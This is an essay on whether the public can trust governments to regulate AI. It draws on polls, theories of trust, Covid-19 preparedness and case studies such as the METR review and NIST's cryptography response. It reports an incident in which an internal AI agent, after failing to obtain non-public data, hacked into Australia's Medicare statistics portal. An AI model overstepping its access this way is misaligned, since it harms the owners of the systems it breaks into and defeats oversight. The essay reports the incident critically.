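Americans want both companies and the government to take responsibility for managing AI. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May, 54% said the tech industry should have "a great deal" of responsibility, 51% said so of the federal government, and 39% of state governments. Voters could give this answer for more than one of them, and the gap between industry and the federal government is within the poll's margin of error. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar result from YouGov's survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. People tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly on their own, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

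Far fewer people expect the government to regulate AI well. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,005 registered voters on 23–26 January, 36% had a great deal or some confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and 63% lacked confidence. In May, two-thirds of the 2,064 adults YouGov surveyed said government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

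Neither major US party has won much confidence on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 57% of registered US voters, including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all. According to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 54% said the same of Congress.

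Support for AI regulation is broad. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% would not. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation in October. Navigator is aligned with the Democrats, but 61% of the Republicans in its survey agreed.

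The share who want more regulation depends on how pollsters ask. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The Center Square reported only 45% in June, from a poll of 2,585 people. In that poll, 23% of voters thought the amount of regulation was about right, 13% wanted less, and about a fifth chose none of these answers. The share who want less regulation is more consistent between polls, and was 12% in Navigator's.

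### Why people want rules from a government they distrust

Many Americans must support compulsory AI safety standards while having little confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In February, 67% had little or no such confidence, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). In September, 86% supported compulsory safety standards. If the February figure still held then, at least 53% of Americans were in both groups, because the two percentages add up to 153%.

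One explanation is that people distrust the government because it has done so little. Someone who says she has no confidence in Washington on AI may mean that Congress has passed no law, and that passing one would restore her confidence. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) provides some evidence for this explanation. It found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought existing rules went far enough, and that much of ideology's effect on support came through that judgement.

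People may also object more to the politicians in charge than to the rules themselves. Navigator asked respondents to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% of people trusted nobody on the list. But experts cannot inspect a company without its consent unless a legislature gives them the power, so people who prefer experts still depend on politicians to appoint and protect them.

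A regulator can be worth having even if people expect it to perform badly. Suppose a voter thinks AI companies would miss half of the dangerous faults in their models, and that a regulator would catch only three in ten of those. She has good reason to distrust both, but with the regulator 35% of the faults get through instead of 50%. This reasoning holds even if she doesn't trust the government more than the companies, and the evidence on whether people do is mixed. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pew, however, found that 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate it.

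### Differences between countries

The best recent comparison between countries is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. The survey first asked people how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Each person then compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, had rules written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

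| | Agreement that AI requires regulation | Preferred aim | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but not statistically significant | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
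| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. The other two gaps were about a quarter as large, so people care much more about what the rules are for than about who writes them. Americans preferred governments to firms as rule-makers, although few of them trust their government on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg also found no significant link between trust in government and support for regulation, which fits the idea that people can want rules without trusting the rule-maker. China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI, were the only ones where people did not favour international rules.

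In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 55% of adults in the median country trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). The share who trusted their country ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, and was about two-thirds or more in Germany, the Netherlands, Israel, Indonesia, Australia and South Africa. In 19 of the countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it.

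Most people outside the United States and China use models that their own government cannot control during development, so their trust in those two governments matters as well. It is much lower. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives medians of 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These answers may say little about AI policy, because trust in a foreign regulator is tied to how favourably people see it in general, according to Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*

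Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The average was 54%, and Singapore was highest at 81%. Ipsos (2026), which surveyed 23,532 people in 32 countries in March and April, also calls the United States an outlier for combining low trust with high nervousness. Among Americans, 64% said AI products made them nervous, and 33% said the products made them excited.

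But the exact level of American trust is hard to establish:

| What pollsters asked Americans about | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Their country's ability to regulate AI effectively (Poushter and colleagues, 2025) | 44% | 47% |
| The federal government's ability to regulate AI properly (Fox News, January 2026) | 36% | 63% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, February 2026) | – | 67% |

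The two Pew results probably differ because some people who distrust the government do not like to say they distrust their country. A change in opinion over time does not explain the difference. When Pew asked about "the U.S. government" in 2024, 62% lacked confidence, so distrust would have had to fall 15 points in a year and then rise 20.

### Trust on other risks

Americans trust their health agencies somewhat more than they trust the government on AI, though the survey questions differed. In January 2026, KFF found that 47% trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable information about vaccines, down from 63% in September 2023. Also in January 2026, 36% told Fox News they were confident in the government on AI. Believing an agency's vaccine information takes less trust than expecting the government to control a powerful industry, so the real gap may be smaller. The CDC is also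 familiar and has a long record, whereas pollsters usually ask about "the government" on AI because AI has no lead agency.

Polls on nuclear weapons tend to measure trust in the president, who alone can order their use. In a January 2018 poll by ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 38% of Americans said they trusted Trump to handle that authority responsibly and 60% said they did not, close to the Fox News figures on AI eight years later. Both results may reflect people's general opinion of the government of the day more than their knowledge of nuclear weapons or AI.

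On climate change, pollsters more often ask whether the government is doing enough. Pew found in 2020 that 65% of Americans thought the federal government was doing too little to reduce the effects of climate change, the same share as in Annenberg's survey on AI. Such a majority wants more action, but people can think a government is doing too little without believing it would act competently if it did more.

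### How firm these opinions are

Trust depends heavily on which party is in power. Between 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. These changes partly cancelled out, so the national figure moved by only five points. Poushter and colleagues found the same pattern abroad, with supporters of the governing party more trusting in most of the 25 countries. A person whose trust changes with the president is not judging whether an agency has the staff and powers to test a frontier model. A change of government can therefore change survey results before any new law has had time to work.

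Many people have also thought little about the subject. In the Ipsos survey, 69% of Americans said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 44% said they knew which products use it. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment suggests that opinions can move easily. Participants chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered about as much as whether it put safety or innovation first. Random ordering keeps this from distorting the study's results, but an ordinary poll that asks one question in one way lacks that protection. About 39% of participants also failed a test of whether they were reading carefully, though excluding them made little difference to the findings.

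Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion on AI to respond to events, as opinion on nuclear energy has done after accidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into several outside systems, which provides an early test. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, about the same as in August 2025. But Navigator found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. The incidents seem to have made existing worries more urgent without making many more people worried.

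These polls asked about regulating AI "effectively", "properly" or "responsibly", and none asked whether people trust a government to prevent a catastrophe. Respondents might have had jobs, scams or children's chatbots in mind. Academic research has the same gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what people can, was almost absent from the empirical studies. It also found that researchers use "trust" to mean several things, from the reliability of a machine to confidence in the institution behind it.

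Stated trust is a poor guide to behavior. Ipsos found that a strong majority of people do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway. Someone who distrusts a health agency might likewise follow its advice once people nearby start dying. Support for regulation may also influence fewer votes than the polls suggest. Although 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet safety standards, AI received 21% in Navigator's list of priorities, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. A legislator who opposes those standards may lose few votes over it if her constituents trust her on prices.

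## Whether trust in governments is warranted

About a third of Americans are confident that their government can regulate AI properly. Whether this confidence is warranted depends on how well the government performs, which opinion polls can't establish. A single government's performance also varies by task. Britain reacted slowly to Covid-19 in early 2020, but that December it was the first country to start a vaccination campaign with a fully tested vaccine.

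### Trust and trustworthiness

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that rebuilding public trust, which politicians often promise to do, is the wrong aim. Trust is only a response to other people, and we have to judge whether they are trustworthy. The investors whom Bernard Madoff defrauded trusted him, and they would have been better off trusting him less.

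O'Neill judges trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a British assessment of the influence of her work, stresses that she applies these standards to specific matters. For example, a parent may sensibly trust a teacher to teach reading but not to drive the school bus.

The political scientist Russell Hardin, whom InterPARES Trust quotes, argued that one person trusts another because she thinks he has his own reasons to take her interests seriously, usually that he wants their relationship to continue. A regular customer can trust a shopkeeper in this way. *Finding Trust in Government* notes Hardin's conclusion that most citizens of large modern societies cannot trust their government at all, because they know too little about what officials want.

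Some scholars reply that Hardin is not describing trust. In *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Farrell reports Lawrence Becker's objection that the calculations Hardin describes amount to knowledge of other people or power over them. Farrell thinks Becker oversimplifies. The dispute matters little to a citizen deciding whether to rely on an agency. If she knows that its officials will lose their jobs for hiding a danger, she has a good reason to rely on them, whether or not this counts as trust.

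Together the two accounts suggest judging a government by its competence, honesty and accountability. The first two criteria come from O'Neill. Her third, reliability, is harder to use because people normally judge it from a long record, and no government has a record of preventing AI takeovers. Hardin's account suggests replacing it with accountability, which gives officials something to lose if they do the job badly.

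An agency has to pass all three parts of the test for the task in question. To warn people about a new virus, for example, officials need the skill and laboratories to detect it and the honesty to report it. O'Neill cautions that many accountability systems meant to make institutions easier to judge have made them harder to judge. She recalls a midwife who complained that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. Accountability depends on whether someone who understands the work can demand an explanation and impose a penalty.

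### What Covid-19 revealed about preparedness

In October 2019, NTI, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States ranked first and Britain second, a few months before COVID-19 reached both countries.

| | Rank in 2019 | Score out of 100 | Reported Covid-19 deaths per million people, roughly |
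|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 3,500 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | 3,400 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 700 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 900 |

The index mainly measured capacities, such as laboratories, plans and laws. It could not measure whether leaders would use them in time. The table is also unfair to the index because countries differ in how old their people are and how well they count deaths. Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for both in a 2023 paper in *BMJ Global Health* and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, though the United States remained a clear exception. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, but their result is plausible. Good laboratories help, but a citizen who knew only that her country had them would have known little about how well it would cope.

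*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, examined why infection rates differed across 177 countries. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates up to September 2021. Countries where people had more trust in the government, or in one another, tended to have lower infection rates. If these links were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 13% of the world's infections, and doing the same for people's trust in one another might have prevented 40%.

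It is far from certain that trust in government itself reduced infections. A government that runs its services well may earn trust over decades and also trace infections quickly, so good administration could explain both the trust and the lower infection rates. If so, persuading people to trust a badly run government would prevent few infections. The surveys of trust predate the pandemic, so a country's handling of Covid-19 cannot have affected its answers, but this does not rule out a common cause. The larger figure for trust between people also suggests that governments were only part of the explanation.

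Britain has examined its record on Covid-19 in more detail than most countries. In 2024 its public inquiry concluded that the widespread belief that the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic had been "dangerously mistaken". The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, called February 2020 a lost month. It cited modelling which suggests that locking down on 16 March, a week earlier than the government did, would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. That estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, but the inquiry also had other evidence that ministers acted too late.

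The same government did other things well. It ordered vaccines early, and it funded a large trial that showed by June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved the lives of severely ill patients. It would have been about right to trust British officials to organise trials and buy vaccines, but not to decide when to impose a lockdown.

The British government's record on honesty during the Covid-19 pandemic was worse than its record on science. A 2016 exercise called Cygnus had exposed weaknesses in its plans for a flu pandemic, and it did not publish the report until October 2020, after a leak. Police later fined Prime Minister Boris Johnson for breaking his own lockdown rules. Britain did better on accountability than the United States, where Congress never set up an independent commission like the one on the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the British inquiry's main findings came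 more than five years after the decisions they criticise, and the inquiry cannot rule on anyone's legal liability.

### The Medicare breach

Australia has provided an early test of how a government copes with a rogue AI agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the government released. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

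OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It told Australia on 10 September, in an email sent at 2.42 am to an address for public tips. Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email the next afternoon. They began checking it on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

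The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI told nobody in the government for the first 83 days, although its security team knew for at least 29 of them. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email arrived.

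Most of the delay was OpenAI's fault, but the government shares the blame because its own systems did not detect the intrusion on any of the 83 days. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that investigators would ask why. The damage was small because the portal held aggregate statistics and no patient records, but a more harmful agent could have used those nine days to break into something else.

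Before the breach, Australia's national audit office had found Services Australia only "partly effective" in managing the privacy of clients' information, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. The agency had no organisation-wide privacy risk plan. The audit gave the public an independent judgement of how carefully the agency managed privacy risks, although it did not test defences against hackers.

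The government was fairly open about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it two weeks after the email, and ministers released almost 100 pages of messages in November at a senator's request. The government has been less open about what it learned. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but has not published the full report. Albanese suggested the reason was national security. Marles said the report shows that the country's cyber defences are very good and that Australians should have "an enormous sense of confidence" in them. There may be good reasons to keep details from hackers, but nobody outside the government can check whether the report supports Marles's claim.

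Accountability was the weakest part of the response. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* put the prime minister's department in charge of the review and had it work with Services Australia, so the agency that missed the breach helped examine the failure. Services Australia's staff had to supply the facts, but an outsider would have been better placed to judge them.

No one has established whether OpenAI broke the law, either. According to Head Topics, the agent broke no current law, while Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. The federal police never investigated because they received no formal report of a crime. The government now plans a regulator that could fine AI companies for hiding incidents or refusing independent checks, and it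 intends to put its new AI standards to Parliament in 2027. Australians would have better reason to trust the government once that regulator had used its powers against a company.

### A review with the evidence removed

Governments also depend on outsiders to learn what happens inside AI companies. One of the most important is METR, a nonprofit in California that tests frontier models. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This matters for existential risk because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous faults.

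METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check. He defended them as a trade-off because publishing the causes of the acceleration could increase the danger.

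His argument is reasonable, but another comparison shows what the public can lose. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that estimate but sounded much more reassuring.

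METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded.

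Readers who cannot see the evidence can still learn something about METR's honesty from its record. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it needs companies to grant it access, and they let it use their models for free. This gives it a reason to avoid offending them. It has still repeatedly criticised a company that could deny it access, which is better evidence of honesty than any policy.

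This is a much stronger reason to trust METR than to trust the US government. No federal law on AI entitles an agency to see the evidence that Anthropic showed METR, so officials who reassure the public about the speed of AI research may know little more than the public does.

### Three days to check a threat to encryption

Officials can respond much faster when they have the expertise and the evidence is public. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. One of its internal models had found the results, which included a new attack described in one of the papers. The US standards agency, NIST, had based its main standards for the quantum era on lattices, so a successful attack could have exposed a great deal of the world's data.

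On 3 December, NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, had also found that the attack does not break those standards. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised everyone to keep moving to the new codes.

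Few citizens can follow the mathematics, but the papers and standards are public, so any cryptographer who found a mistake in NIST's assessment could build a reputation by exposing it. NIST had also learned from an earlier failure. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had approved. NIST withdrew the generator and later chose its quantum-resistant standards through an open contest in which outsiders tried to break the candidate algorithms.

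That same week, US officials urged organisations to replace older encryption faster because of other, still unpublished discoveries. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, a report in The Record, notes that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Nobody outside the governments concerned can test that judgement as they can test NIST's.

### Secret programmes

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how completely secrecy can prevent outsiders from judging whether a government deserves trust. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then greatly expanded its work on these weapons, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, and it was more dangerous because they were highly competent.

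On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB took the hospital's records, but two pathologists hid tissue samples and notes. In the 1980s the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, an expert on biological weapons, heard the official explanation from Soviet doctors and officials and found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team that mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and showed that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

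An expert who had questioned Soviet officials in person could not tell that the story was false, so an ordinary citizen had no chance of doing so. She could still have noticed that the government allowed no inspections, free press or independent courts. These facts did not prove that it was lying about the meat, but they made its denial very weak evidence.

Secrecy also makes honest governments harder to believe. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were still running one in secret. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991. The same problem affects promises about military AI, such as the one Trump and Xi reportedly made in November.

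### When distrust helps and when it harms

Distrust in government may have contributed to deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic. In a 2023 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz matched death records to voter registration in Florida and Ohio. After all adults became eligible for a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among registered Republicans than among registered Democrats, and the gap was wider in counties with lower vaccination rates. The researchers did not measure trust or know which individuals had been vaccinated, but vaccine refusal is a likely explanation. Distrust can also fulfil itself by weakening institutions that people need. Voters who think an agency is useless are less likely to object when a government cuts its staff, and the cuts make the agency worse at its job.

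Misplaced trust is harmful too. Hardin notes in *Trust* that David Hume and James Madison distrusted government throughout their work, and Madison helped design a constitution in which each branch can check the others. At a press conference on 26 February 2020, President Trump held up a copy of the Global Health Security Index's ranking as evidence that the United States was well prepared. People who believed him had less reason to ask whether hospitals had enough masks.

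The Volcker Alliance's *Can Governments Earn Our Trust?* observes that agencies like to be transparent when it helps them, and that more transparency sometimes lowers trust. Lower trust can be an improvement if people have learned that an agency has been performing badly, because their opinion of it becomes more accurate and its managers come under pressure.

Following a government's warning takes much less trust than accepting its reassurance. Suppose that masks and extra food cost a household $100 and would spare it $20,000 of harm if a reported outbreak is real. Buying them is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 0.5% chance of being right. If officials instead say there is no danger, the household should save its $100 only if the chance that they are wrong is below 0.5%. So if a government is right nine times out of ten, it makes sense to follow its warnings when doing so costs little,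 but to question its reassurances.

Governments need stronger evidence for advice that is more burdensome to follow. If the precaution cost $10,000, the warning would have to be right more than half the time to justify taking it. A government should therefore give people much more evidence when it asks them to accept long school closures or a halt to profitable AI research than when it recommends masks.

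### What a citizen can check

The most obvious evidence for trusting a government, that no catastrophe has happened, is extremely weak. Suppose a careless agency leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a good one reduces it to 0.5%. Over 20 years, the careless agency has an 82% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the good one 90%, so a clean record barely distinguishes them. A demanding exercise is far more informative. If good agencies pass it 90% of the time and careless ones 30%, a single pass triples the odds that the agency is good.

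A citizen without expertise can look for other signs that a bad agency would find hard to fake:

| | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Results of realistic exercises, and the share of the lessons that the agency has acted on | A written plan, a large budget or a high place in a ranking |
| Honesty | The agency publishes its own mistakes before a leak or a court forces it to | Officials express confidence on the basis of an unpublished report |
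| Accountability | A named official answers for the task, and an outsider can demand evidence and impose a penalty | The agency helps to investigate itself |

Much of the evidence needed to judge whether governments can be trusted to prepare for pandemics is available. By June 2020, British officials had fully acted on only eight of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus, which people can recognise as a poor result without understanding virology. Auditors and parliamentary committees can supply such figures before a disaster if governments publish the lessons.

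AI and weapons involve real secrets, so governments and companies cannot publish everything. The next best arrangement is to let independent reviewers see the secret evidence, publish their conclusions, and describe what they had to leave out, as METR did. Their conclusions are more credible if the agency or company did not choose the reviewers and cannot dismiss them. They are more credible still when people with opposing interests agree, as when a company's rivals accept that its model is safe.

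The White House Accord falls short of this because its outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the public may never learn what they found.
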